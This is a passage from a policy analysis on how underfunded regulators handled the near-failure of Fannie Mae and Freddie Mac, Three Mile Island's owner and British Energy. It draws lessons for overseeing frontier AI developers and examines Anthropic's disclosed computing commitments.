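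The lawsuits came from the union at the bureau, which had about 1,700 employees, and from states and consumer groups that relied on its work. An AI safety office with twenty staff and no union might have nobody with both the legal standing and the money to go to court if its leaders refuse to ask for its budget, unless its statute gives someone, such as a state attorney general, the right to sue.

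## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: a small regulator and a government rescue

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau kept some income through its crisis because Congress doesn't vote on its budget each year. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), a US agency that supervised only two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had no such protection. Both companies nearly collapsed in 2008, and the federal government has controlled them ever since.

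Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from the banks and other lenders that make them, which gives the lenders cash for new loans. They bundle most of these mortgages into securities and sell them to investors, promising to pay if the borrowers don't. In return they keep a small part of the borrowers' interest as a fee. Before 2008 they also kept many mortgages and securities as investments, bought almost entirely with borrowed money. According to *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, 2015), the two companies owned or guaranteed 40 percent of American single-family mortgage debt in 2007, up from 7 percent in 1981.

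### The assumed guarantee

Fannie Mae began as a government agency in 1938, and Congress moved it into private ownership in 1968. Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Both eventually had ordinary shareholders who wanted profits, but their charters also gave them the public purpose of keeping mortgage money available, along with privileges such as a line of credit at the Treasury. The government had twice helped troubled companies of this type, so lenders assumed it would rescue these two, although their securities carried explicit disclaimers that they were not government obligations.

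Frame and colleagues cite estimates that investors' belief in government backing let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrow at rates 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points lower than their own finances justified. The companies had about $1.6 trillion of debt in mid-2008, so the saving on that debt alone was worth roughly $3 billion to $6.5 billion a year. Home buyers got part of it. Before the crisis, mortgages that the companies were allowed to buy had interest rates 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower than mortgages too large for them to buy.

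The belief also created moral hazard. Lenders who expected the Treasury to repay them had little reason to charge Fannie Mae more for taking risks, so it was mostly up to the regulator to limit those risks.

### A regulator for two companies

In 1992 Congress split supervision of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac between the Department of Housing and Urban Development and OFHEO, an independent office within it. The department set goals for how many of the companies' mortgages had to serve lower-income buyers and neglected areas, while OFHEO supervised only their financial safety. OFHEO's powers were weak. It could examine the companies and take some enforcement action, but it couldn't raise their minimum capital requirement, which Congress had set in the statute. GAO told Congress in 2008 that, unlike bank regulators, OFHEO also couldn't limit the companies' growth when their capital fell too low.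 It could take legal control of a failing company, but it had no money to run one and no way to make shareholders and lenders absorb the losses.

The two companies paid for OFHEO through compulsory fees, but Congress decided each year how much OFHEO could spend (Wall 2017). New York has chosen the same arrangement for its frontier AI office.

OFHEO reported in 2006 that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had worked to keep the agency's funding low and subject to the yearly vote. Armando Falcon, who ran the agency for several years, thought a bank regulator's funding would have given him 60 examiners instead of 10 to 15. Wall also cites an estimate by Common Cause, a campaign group, that the companies spent more than $180 million on politics over the election cycles from 2000 to 2008, about three times OFHEO's budget for 2007.

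Congress voted on OFHEO's budget every year. For fiscal 2002, one House panel held the agency to a $1 million increase, although the White House wanted more (Inside Mortgage Finance's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Again Cuts Down White House Budget Request*). Freddie Mac then had to correct its past earnings by $5 billion, and OFHEO began investigating Fannie Mae's accounts too. The White House asked for another $19.3 million, which would have raised the budget by 48 percent (National Mortgage News' *White House seeks more money for OFHEO*). The Senate approved $7.5 million for the investigations but reserved 60 percent of OFHEO's whole budget for auditors and audit support, and the agency objected that this could hamper its other supervision (National Mortgage News' *OFHEO questions funding restrictions*). In 2004, during the Fannie Mae investigation, a proposal in Congress would have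 withheld part of OFHEO's money until Falcon resigned.

OFHEO eventually got most of the increase. By early 2007 its budget was $60 million, but a stopgap spending law had frozen it there, and James Lockhart, Falcon's successor, warned of a $7.5 million shortfall. The companies then held or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages, so the agency had a little over a dollar a year to oversee each $100,000 of them.

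Congress knew how to fix this years before it acted. OFHEO had repeatedly asked to be removed from the appropriations process, with President George W. Bush's support, but Inside Mortgage Finance's *OFHEO Facing Opposition in Bid to be Removed From Appropriations Process* reported surprisingly stiff resistance. In October 2005 the House debated a bill for a new regulator that would charge the companies directly, spend the money without a yearly vote and set the companies' minimum capital (Congressional Record, 2005). The House passed the bill, but the full Senate never voted on its own version. Congress did not create such a regulator until July 2008, a little over five weeks before the takeover.

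### How little capital the law required

A company's capital is what it would have left after paying all its debts, so it shows how much the company can lose before its lenders lose money. The 1992 law set the minimum at

2.5% × the company's own assets + 0.45% × the securities it had guaranteed for other investors

Under the second percentage, a company that guarantees 1,000 mortgages of $200,000 each, $200 million in all, needs only $900,000 of capital. If each foreclosure costs it 40 percent of the loan, or $80,000, the twelfth uses up the capital. Fannie Mae was charging about 0.21 percent a year on new loans in early 2009, which would bring in $420,000 a year and pay for five more foreclosures. A company that kept the same mortgages as its own assets would need $5 million of capital, although the risk of default would be the same.

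The ratio looked reasonable for a long time. Between 1971 and 2007 Fannie Mae lost an average of about 0.04 percent of its mortgage book a year, so capital of 0.45 percent would have covered eleven years of losses. Between 2008 and 2011 it lost about 0.52 percent a year, enough to use up that capital in less than a year.

At the end of 2007 the companies together reported about $71 billion of capital against $5.2 trillion of assets and guarantees, or 1.4 percent. By June 2008 the ratio had fallen to 1 percent. The June figures below come from the balance sheets that Frame and colleagues reproduce, with the legal minimum calculated from the formula.

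| June 30, 2008 ($ billions) | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Own assets | 885.9 | 879.0 |
| Guarantees to other investors | 2,289.9 | 1,409.9 |
| Minimum capital under the formula | 32.5 | 28.3 |
| Capital as the law counted it | 46.9 | 37.1 |
| Capital in the company's accounts | 41.2 | 12.9 |
| The same without deferred tax assets | 20.6 | −5.5 |

Both companies met the legal minimum for capital, even with a surcharge that OFHEO had added after the accounting scandals. Freddie Mac passed because the law ignored $24.2 billion of its paper losses. The last row excludes, as bank regulators would have, tax credits that a company can use only if it earns profits, which neither was likely to do soon. On that basis, Freddie Mac had already lost all its capital. A loss of 65 cents on every $100 that Fannie Mae owned or guaranteed would have wiped it out.

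Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's actual losses from 2008 to 2011 were about $230 billion, not counting dividends to the Treasury. That was more than three times their capital at the end of 2007, but only about 4.4 percent of what they then owned or guaranteed. Fannie Mae's capital rules are now much stricter. In late 2025 it would have needed about $190 billion of eligible capital to meet its full requirement, according to National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae’s earnings rise, equity nears $106B*. That is almost six times the 2008 minimum.

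### The takeover

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became more important to the housing market when private investors stopped buying riskier mortgage securities in the summer of 2007. They lost $8.7 billion in the second half of that year. Congress responded in February 2008 by letting them buy larger mortgages, and OFHEO lifted its limits on their investments and reduced the capital surcharge so that they could buy more. In the year to June 2008 they added over $600 billion of mortgage exposure.

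Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's share prices fell from between $25 and $30 in April to below $10 in mid-July. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for authority to invest unlimited sums in the companies, telling senators that if people knew he had this power, he might not have to use it. President Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act on July 30. The act gave Paulson this authority until the end of 2009 and replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which could set its own budget, charge the companies for it and raise their minimum capital. The FHFA could also put them into receivership, which would let it break up a failed company and decide who bore the losses.

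On September 6 the FHFA instead put both companies into conservatorship with their boards' consent, and Paulson announced it the next day. The FHFA took over the powers of their directors, executives and shareholders, replaced both chief executives, and told the companies to keep buying mortgages and paying their debts. Lockhart, who now ran the FHFA, also banned them from lobbying, although the Heritage Foundation's *Is Mel Watt Setting up Another Bailout?* cites a later Bloomberg report that Fannie Mae lobbied anyway.

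Frame and colleagues give several reasons for choosing conservatorship over receivership. Receivership would have let the companies' trading partners cancel financial contracts within days, in the middle of a panic. The law also required the FHFA to sell any replacement company within five years, and nobody knew how far house prices would fall. Paulson thought of conservatorship as a "time out" that would force Congress to decide what to do with the companies.

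The rescue reassured lenders at first. On the next trading day, the extra interest investors demanded to hold the companies' mortgage securities instead of Treasury bonds fell by about half a percentage point. Mortgage rates fell by about 0.4 points within a week. The improvement didn't last, because the bank Lehman Brothers failed a week later and investors pulled out of almost all investments.

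### What the Treasury promised, paid and got back

Paulson also signed a purchase agreement with each company. Whenever a company's debts exceeded its assets, the Treasury would cover the difference in exchange for special shares, which paid a 10 percent annual dividend and ranked ahead of all other shares. The Treasury also got the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's ordinary shares, just under the 80 percent that would have brought the companies' debts onto the government's books.

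| | Fannie Mae | Freddie Mac |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in September 2008 | $100bn | $100bn |
| Limit from February 2009 | $200bn | $200bn |
| Limit from December 2009 to the end of 2012 | None | None |
| Drawn, 2008–2011 | $116.1bn | $71.3bn |
| Dividends paid by the end of 2014 | $134.5bn | $91.0bn |

Paying the dividend didn't reduce what a company owed. If a company had drawn $100 billion, it had to pay $10 billion a year. If it earned only $8 billion, it had to draw another $2 billion from the Treasury to cover the rest, which raised the next year's dividend to $10.2 billion. In August 2012 the Treasury and the FHFA replaced the fixed dividend with a "sweep" of nearly all the companies' profits. The companies soon became very profitable, and in 2013 they paid $130 billion.

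Shareholders argued that the sweep took money that belonged to them. A jury agreed, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against the FHFA of about $812 million including interest. The court refused a rehearing in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. Frame and colleagues argue that the companies haven't necessarily repaid the public just because their dividends exceeded their draws. The Treasury took a risk that no private investor would have accepted at that price, and it never collected the fee it was entitled to for standing behind them. That is a good reason for the government to earn more than it put in, but it doesn't show that the FHFA was free to change the terms four years later.

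The rescue protected some lenders who didn't need it. Ordinary shares fell from about $60 to less than $1 within a year, but holders of subordinated debt, who had agreed in writing to a higher risk of loss, got every payment. Frame and colleagues think that imposing losses on these lenders might have discouraged similar risk-taking elsewhere. Holders of the companies' ordinary debt and mortgage securities also lost nothing, and it would have been much harder to impose losses on them. Banks around the world relied on those securities, and foreign governments, mainly through their central banks, held almost $1 trillion of them.

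### Conservatorship in practice

The FHFA became responsible for both regulating and running Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2010 the Treasury wanted to help struggling homeowners by forgiving part of their mortgages. The FHFA refused to let the companies take part because it worried that other borrowers would stop paying in order to qualify. Timothy Geithner, then treasury secretary, later wrote that it was "amazing how little actual authority we had" over companies that depended on his department's cash. The chair of a U.S. House hearing in the 115th Congress (2017–2018) called the FHFA's double role "an obvious conflict", according to the House record.

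The 2008 law in which Congress created the stronger regulator had already widened the agency's job by making it responsible for setting housing goals, which another department used to do. Until then, housing policy and financial safety had been separate, at least on paper.

The FHFA's independence has also shrunk. Like the consumer bureau's director, its director has a five-year term that Congress meant to protect, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a president could dismiss the director at will. KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) reports that Bill Pulte, whom President Trump appointed in March 2025, removed many of the companies' board members and made himself chairman of both, although federal law bars the FHFA director from holding a position at either company. The FHFA says he has the authority. One of the board members he removed, the economist Simon Johnson, called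 it "striking and extremely weird". According to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its board owes its duties only to the FHFA, so Pulte chairs a board that answers to the agency he heads.

The president can therefore use the companies for housing policy without a vote in Congress. On October 22, 2026, Trump ordered the FHFA to set up a pilot program in which both companies would look for borrowers who no longer needed mortgage insurance, and to expand the use of cheaper alternatives to title insurance, subject to safety conditions (Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Executive Order Addresses Mortgage Insurance, Title Insurance Costs* (2026)).

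The companies are healthy enough that their finances no longer explain the government's control. Fannie Mae had a net worth of $116.5 billion at the end of June 2026. In August 2025 the administration planned to sell up to $30 billion of shares in the companies, but Coen (2026, *Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the First Time Aren’t on*) thought that new capital rules could delay a release past the end of Trump's term in January 2029. In June Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence, and analysts doubted that he could do both jobs and end the conservatorships (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). On October 20 Treasury Secretary Bessent put off the question of ownership to "the next year, the year after" (Mueller, 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*). Judging by its headline, a mid-November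 article by Pascus (2026, *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie*) treated the effort as over for now.

Investors now know that the government will pay, and they would charge more if it withdrew its support. That could raise mortgage rates, which no administration wants to be responsible for. The government could promise support openly and charge the companies for it, but home buyers might end up paying that charge too. The Treasury also has a claim on the companies, now about $388 billion, which has grown since 2019 as they have kept their profits. If the Treasury converted it into ordinary shares, the existing shareholders would be left with very little.

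### A weak regulator or a housing policy?

One explanation for the failure is that OFHEO's mandate was too weak. OFHEO had a single goal, as advocates of narrow mandates recommend, but it couldn't raise the minimum capital, hire enough examiners or protect its budget from the companies. Wall argues that controlling the budget let Congress weaken supervision, which would have been hard to do by passing a law.

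The other explanation is that Congress wanted cheap mortgages and so created a weak regulator. It put OFHEO inside the housing department. Between 1996 and 2007 the government raised the share of the companies' purchases that had to serve low- and moderate-income households from 40 percent to 55 percent. Higher capital requirements would have made mortgages more expensive, and Frame and colleagues recall that supporters of the companies portrayed reform as an attack on the American Dream. On this view, a better-funded OFHEO would have faced the same opposition.

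The role of the housing goals in the companies' losses is disputed. The companies owned over $300 billion of riskier private mortgage securities at the end of 2007, and some of these counted towards the goals. But the securities were also attractive investments, and the companies were losing business to Wall Street firms with looser standards. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis concluded in 2011 that the goals had contributed only marginally to the companies' losses. One of its members, Peter Wallison, dissented and blamed government housing policy for the crisis as a whole.

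The evidence fits a combination of housing policy and weak regulation better than either alone. Congress left OFHEO weak for sixteen years because of its housing policy, and that weakness let the companies take so much risk with so little capital. The housing goals probably mattered less than the capital rule, because a company with three or four times as much capital could have bought the same mortgages and survived most or all of the losses. More examiners might not have been enough, because critics of the companies had mostly worried about changes in interest rates, and few people expected house prices to fall nationwide. In 2002 Fannie Mae published a paper by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors that put the risk of its insolvency very low.

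### How far the comparison with AI goes

The new AI bodies resemble OFHEO in some ways. OFHEO supervised two companies, and the AI bodies supervise only a few more. In both cases the companies are far richer than their supervisor and can afford to lobby against its budget every year. Some investors may also assume that Washington wouldn't let a leading AI developer collapse, though nobody has measured a discount on its borrowing like the one Fannie Mae had.

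The FRONTIER Act would repeat one of the mistakes of 1992 by setting its thresholds in statute, where the regulator couldn't tighten them. Congress set the mortgage companies' minimum capital the same way.

AI companies may be less united than the mortgage companies were. Wall points out that Congress sometimes pushes for stricter rules when part of an industry would gain from them, as when small banks fought a plan to lower large banks' capital requirements before 2008. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had nearly identical interests, and OFHEO supervised no competitor that wanted it to be tougher. The heads of Anthropic and Meta already disagree about how much regulation they want, so legislators at least hear from both sides. That would change if the leading companies agreed on a weak standard.

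The biggest difference from an AI developer is that a mortgage company's losses come in dollars. OFHEO could have estimated how much Freddie Mac would lose if house prices fell 20 percent and compared that with its capital. Nobody has an equivalent ratio for the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company, so the developer's balance sheet might look excellent until the disaster. An AI regulator would have more trouble proving that a company was unsafe than OFHEO did, and even OFHEO couldn't get the law changed in time.

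The government created Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, wrote their charters and gave them access to the Treasury decades before they failed. By the time they did, a new law had named the agency in charge and supplied the money. AI developers have no federal charters, and it is uncertain whether any US authority could take over a developer in the same way.

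## Three Mile Island and British Energy: nuclear operators short of money

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owed money, so the Treasury could steady them by promising to provide it. A nuclear power company also has reactors that need skilled staff every day, whether or not the company can pay them. General Public Utilities (GPU), the owner of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, nearly went bankrupt after the accident there in 1979. British Energy ran out of cash in 2002 without having had an accident.

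### Three Mile Island after the accident

On March 28, 1979, the second of the plant's two reactors partly melted down, about three months after it entered service. It never brought in revenue again, but GPU's staff still had to keep about 100 tons of damaged fuel cool and stop contaminated water from escaping. The NRC ordered GPU to keep the undamaged reactor shut too, and that reactor didn't run again until October 1985.

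Buying expensive replacement electricity for its 1.5 million customers brought GPU close to a financial crisis, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980). GPU also needed $500 million to $600 million to clean up and repair the reactor and another $2 billion to $3 billion to invest in the rest of its system. In 1981 the estimated cost of the cleanup passed $1 billion, and GAO expected $570 million of it to be unfunded at the end of the year. By then, GPU's customers had paid an extra $202 million for replacement power.

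State commissions set the prices charged by GPU, the company that owned Three Mile Island. Pennsylvania's commission stopped GPU from charging customers for the closed reactors, and in 1980 it barred GPU's local subsidiary from spending customers' payments on cleanup costs that insurance didn't cover. This reasonably protected customers, who hadn't caused the accident, but it left the NRC demanding a cleanup from a company whose main source of income state commissions controlled.

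The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could approve or reject each step of the cleanup, fine the plant's owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), and keep the undamaged reactor shut. It couldn't lend GPU money, raise electricity prices or make a bank help. Its toughest order, keeping the reactor shut, also made GPU poorer. The NRC had no experience of cleaning up a commercial reactor and improvised at first.

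GPU survived on bank credit and on a Pennsylvania price decision in January 1982 that improved its cash flow. The bank credit was its only outside financing, according to GAO's *Views on S. 1606 and Status of Cleanup Effort* (1982).

### Who paid for the cleanup

The cleanup took nearly 12 years and cost about $973 million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Cleanup*. Insurance paid for most of the early work. In July 1981 Pennsylvania's governor, Dick Thornburgh, proposed splitting the remaining $760 million. GPU would pay $245 million, the federal government and the rest of the nuclear industry $190 million each, insurers $90 million, Pennsylvania $30 million and New Jersey $15 million. Other utilities contributed, although Congress never passed a law requiring them to.

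GPU's share fell mostly on its customers. They had put in $246 million and the company $82 million, according to a 1985 GPU press release cited in *Three Mile Island-2*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The federal share came through a $189 million Energy Department programme. When the White House budget office tried to cut the programme's last $20 million in late 1985, Denton (1985), who ran the NRC's reactor office, wrote that it seemed "like the wrong time to be cutting back on this work". The NRC did not control the money, which was in the Energy Department's budget.

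People living near the plant were paid much faster. Insurers had $140 million available for the public's claims, and their adjusters were ready to advance living expenses by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts total claims and litigation at about $71 million, or 7 percent of the cleanup cost. The backstop for victims was in place and large enough, but nobody had arranged one to pay for cleaning up the site.

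The NRC has since required operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each reactor site, to cover stabilising and decontaminating the plant after an accident. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since the mid-1980s, so the minimum would pay for only a little over a third of a cleanup as expensive as Three Mile Island's.

### How British Energy ran out of cash

The British government sold British Energy to investors in 1996 for £2.1 billion. The company's eight nuclear stations produced about a fifth of the electricity used in England and Wales and half of Scotland's. It also took on the cost of dismantling the stations and dealing with their spent fuel.

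It cost British Energy £20 to £25 to produce a megawatt-hour. Wholesale prices then fell by about 40 percent, partly because ministers had opened the market to more competition and changed its trading rules. Officials had expected a fall of at least 10 to 15 percent, according to *Risk Management* (2004), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament. The company's forecasts imply that each £1 fall in the price per megawatt-hour cost it about £60 million a year.

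British Energy's costs didn't fall when its prices did. About a third of them were payments to the state-owned British Nuclear Fuels, largely for handling spent fuel, under contracts whose prices rose with retail inflation. Rival generators had bought supply businesses with household customers, most of whom didn't switch supplier when wholesale prices dropped. British Energy bought one such business, decided it was too small, and sold it 14 months later. It also paid £650 million for a coal-fired station and soon wrote off half its value.

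Meanwhile, British Energy kept paying its shareholders. In 1999 it paid a special dividend of £432 million, more than its entire decommissioning fund was worth three years later. The directors considered cutting the 2002 dividend but kept it because an earlier cut had lowered the share price by 15 percent in a day.

In the summer of 2002 American investors showed little interest in a British Energy bond issue, and a vibration problem closed the company's Torness station. By the end of August the company had £78 million in cash, which probably wouldn't last through September. It could still draw £610 million from its banks, but the directors thought that borrowing money the company might never repay could be illegal. On September 5 they asked the government for help.

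### What officials knew

The Department of Trade and Industry had seen this danger when it sold the company. Britain's treaty obligations required the state to deal with the stations and their waste if British Energy couldn't. Both the auditors and a parliamentary committee told the department to watch the company's finances, but the sale gave officials no right to see its accounts.

In May 2000 British Energy warned the department that a 20 percent fall in prices would threaten its survival. Officials read stockbrokers' reports, which were more optimistic, and concluded in June that the company "might be overdoing the gloom". No one in the department was specifically responsible for managing the risk until early 2002. The company then invited the department's advisers to examine its books, and in April they warned that it would have serious trouble refinancing its debts within six to nine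 months.

The department decided to wait until the company was in "publicly evident distress", because companies asking for favours do exaggerate, officials took the dividends as a sign of health, and the European Commission might have ruled that early help was illegal state aid. But the delay allowed the company to pay another dividend, and it left the government negotiating with a company that was weeks from insolvency.

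### What the nuclear inspectorate could do

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed the stations, had no power over dividends or fuel contracts. In 2002 it worked with the department on a plan for running the stations safely if British Energy became insolvent, and it explained why it might not be able to regulate an insolvent operator.

In a British insolvency, an administrator takes over the company and works for its creditors. British Energy would still have held the licences, but its administrator would have had no duty to put safety first. The inspectorate could have ordered improvements that the company had no money to make. The inspectorate also feared that experienced staff would leave. Bringing in another operator would have been slow because the law didn't allow a direct transfer of a nuclear licence.

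Closing the stations wouldn't have solved the problem either. There was too little room elsewhere for the spent fuel, so some reactors would have had to keep theirs for years, with staff to control and cool it. The grid operator also expected demand to exceed supply by 20 percent by January 2003 if all the stations in England and Wales closed, which would have meant power cuts.

Suppose a station earns £200 million a year and costs £190 million to run, including £140 million for staff, cooling and guards that it would still need after a shutdown. An order to close the station turns a £10 million annual surplus into a £140 million annual loss. The inspector who gives the order has no budget to cover the loss, and the operator no longer has the income, so customers, creditors, other operators or taxpayers have to pay. In November 2002 the department's advisers calculated that closing any of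 the eight stations early would lose money, from £60 million at Dungeness B to £839 million at Sizewell B, even at the low prices of the time.

The inspectorate's parent body wanted the insolvency rules changed, and in 2006 the auditors recommended that the department consider legislation. Parliament legislated in 2022, but only for new nuclear companies financed under a particular scheme. A court can put such a company under a special administrator to keep its station generating, and the government can lend the money.

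### The rescue

On September 9, 2002, the government gave British Energy a credit line of up to £410 million, and on September 26 it raised the limit to £650 million. The company sold its stakes in North American reactors and had repaid everything, with interest, by the end of 2003.

The loan gave the government time to choose between insolvency and restructuring. According to the National Audit Office's *The restructuring of British Energy* (2006), the department's advisers estimated that an insolvency would cost taxpayers £1.2 billion to £2.5 billion and a restructuring £1.4 billion to £2.5 billion. Because the estimates were so close, the government chose restructuring on the basis of other risks. In an insolvency, the company might have lost staff and its valuable Canadian lease, and the administrator wouldn't have answered to the government.

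The restructuring took until January 2005. Creditors exchanged their claims for new bonds and 97.5 percent of the shares, and the old shareholders kept 2.5 percent. The government took over the existing spent fuel contracts, worth about £2.6 billion. A Nuclear Liabilities Fund, which grew out of the old decommissioning fund, became responsible for dismantling the stations (£2.4 billion) and for other waste (£0.35 billion), and the government promised to cover any shortfall.

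In return, British Energy gave the fund £275 million of its bonds, payments of about £20 million a year, and a "cash sweep" of 65 percent of its spare cash, which the fund could convert into shares. In a year with £300 million of spare cash, the fund would receive £195 million from the sweep. In a bad year it would receive nothing from the sweep, so the fund had the least money when the company was most likely to fail again. The auditors criticised the fund's dependence on the company's finances.

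| Value of holdings (£ million) | September 2002 | January 2005 | February 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shareholders | 307 | 66 | 107 |
| Main creditors | 834 | 1,871 | 3,867 |
| Taxpayers, after nuclear liabilities | – | −233 | 2,466 |

Creditors did extremely well, mainly because electricity prices rose sharply after the deal. They had taken a risk, since their holdings were worth £289 million less when they signed in October 2003 than before the crisis. The sweep gave the public a large part of the gain, and it was part of the original deal, unlike the later sweep of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's profits.

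The *Forty-Third Report* of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the state had always carried the liabilities in practice, whatever the terms of the privatisation. The French state-owned company EDF bought British Energy in January 2009. The sale, examined in the National Audit Office's *The sale of the Government's interest in British Energy* (2010), raised £4.4 billion for the government's remaining stake, and the money went into the fund. This was not enough, because estimates of the cost of dismantling the stations kept rising, and taxpayers have put more than £10 billion into the fund since 2020.

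### Money set aside in advance

A reactor earns its income first and costs a fortune to dismantle later, when it earns nothing. Regulators therefore make operators save for decommissioning while the plant runs. The NRC calculates a minimum for each American reactor. For a mid-sized pressurised water reactor like the damaged one at Three Mile Island, it is

$(75 + 0.0088 × P) million × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

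where P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and L, E and B show how many times the costs of labour, energy and waste burial have multiplied since 1986. With P at 2,772, the first part comes to $99 million. If labour and energy cost three times as much as in 1986 and burial ten times as much, which are invented figures, the minimum is about $450 million.

The formula assumes an ordinary reactor at the end of its life. A 2018 estimate put the cost of dismantling what remains at Three Mile Island at $1.32 billion, and the owner and a prospective buyer later lowered the estimate to $1.06 billion, according to RadWaste Monitor. The owners had saved nothing for this work before the accident.

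Saving for decommissioning works only if the plant runs as long as expected. At a real return of 3.5 percent, a fund needs £64 million today to pay a £1 billion bill in 80 years. If the plant closes early and the bill comes 20 years sooner, the fund needs £127 million, and the operator has stopped contributing.

British Energy's original fund had other weaknesses. It covered only decommissioning, which made up £0.7 billion of the £5.6 billion of liabilities at privatisation. The company was supposed to pay for the rest, mostly spent fuel, out of future income. In an insolvency, the fund would have had to claim any unpaid contributions alongside the other creditors.

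Transferring the duty to a small company can weaken it as well. When EnergySolutions, a nuclear services firm, wanted a subsidiary to take over the damaged Three Mile Island reactor, Pennsylvania's environment secretary, Patrick McDonnell, asked who would be responsible if the subsidiary ran out of money and ceased to exist (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2020). The sale went ahead in December 2020. Dismantling is due to finish in 2037, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *TMI Update* (2024), and the group still argues the fund is too small.

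### Sharing the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with harm to the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for every large American reactor. Each site first buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs the public more than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to $158 million per reactor plus a 5 percent surcharge. The most that victims could receive is therefore

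$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

An accident with $10 billion of claims would cost owners $100 million per reactor. They don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the money would take just over four years. Operators must also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

Operators owe nothing above the limit. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the act doesn't specify where that money would come from. Critics call the limit a subsidy, because operators don't have to insure against the worst accidents. The industry says it couldn't build reactors without the limit. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8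 billion.

No American accident has yet cost more than the first layer covers, so nobody knows how reliably companies would pay into the second. They would have to stay solvent for years after another company's accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined this risk in 2004, when limited liability companies, whose owners can normally lose only what they invested, had begun to own reactors. With 95 reactors in the pool, it loses only about 1 percent of its money for each reactor whose owner can't pay. A pool of five AI developers with equal shares would lose 20 percent if one went bankrupt.

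Neither Price-Anderson nor the on-site insurance would have helped British Energy. Both pay after an accident, but British Energy lacked money for wages and fuel contracts while its reactors were working normally. A decommissioning fund wouldn't have paid those bills either, because its money is for taking the plant apart.

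## Who would rescue a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer could run out of cash without an accident, as British Energy did, because the largest developers have agreed many years in advance to pay for computing.

### What the developers have promised to pay

Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. It released its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26 and has since amended it. By November 10 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. The company may also pay $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that don't fix a sum, according to National Law Review's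 *Anthropic’s S-1*.

In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and reported a net loss of $104 billion. About $94 billion of the loss was an accounting charge that used no cash. Anthropic recorded it because notes it had sold to investors, which can be converted into shares, became more valuable as the company did. Comparing revenue with upcoming bills is more useful than looking at the loss. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the next year.

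Anthropic isn't close to failing, though. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. That would cover its data center commitments for two years even if every customer left. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion. British Energy, by contrast, had less than a month's cash when it asked for help.

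The danger comes later, as more equipment arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If revenue fell by half, to $34 billion a year, when the five deals were costing their full $103 billion, Anthropic would be short $69 billion a year before it paid any staff, and its September cash and credit would last about two years. It could probably lease some of the equipment to others or renegotiate, but it would be bargaining when its competitors also had computing to spare.

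Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026). If a safety regulator kept the company's new models off the market for half a year, Anthropic could therefore lose much of its income while still having to pay for computing.

OpenAI publishes much less. It had signed $1.1 trillion of agreements with chip and cloud companies by November 2025, according to Quartz. That month, Sam Altman put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualized revenue to end the year just over $20 billion. OpenAI has since filed confidentially to sell shares, but Altman has said the sale won't happen in 2026, so outsiders can't yet compare its income with its bills.

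Other frontier developers have rich parent companies. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which made more than $100 billion of profit in 2025 and could cover a year of losses at DeepMind without borrowing. Meta runs its own laboratory, and xAI is part of SpaceX. The risk for these developers is that the parent loses interest and closes the laboratory, or moves the models into a subsidiary with little money, much as Pennsylvania's environment secretary feared would happen with the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, so they depend on the confidence of investors and lenders until their income catches up with their commitments.

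### Help from the suppliers

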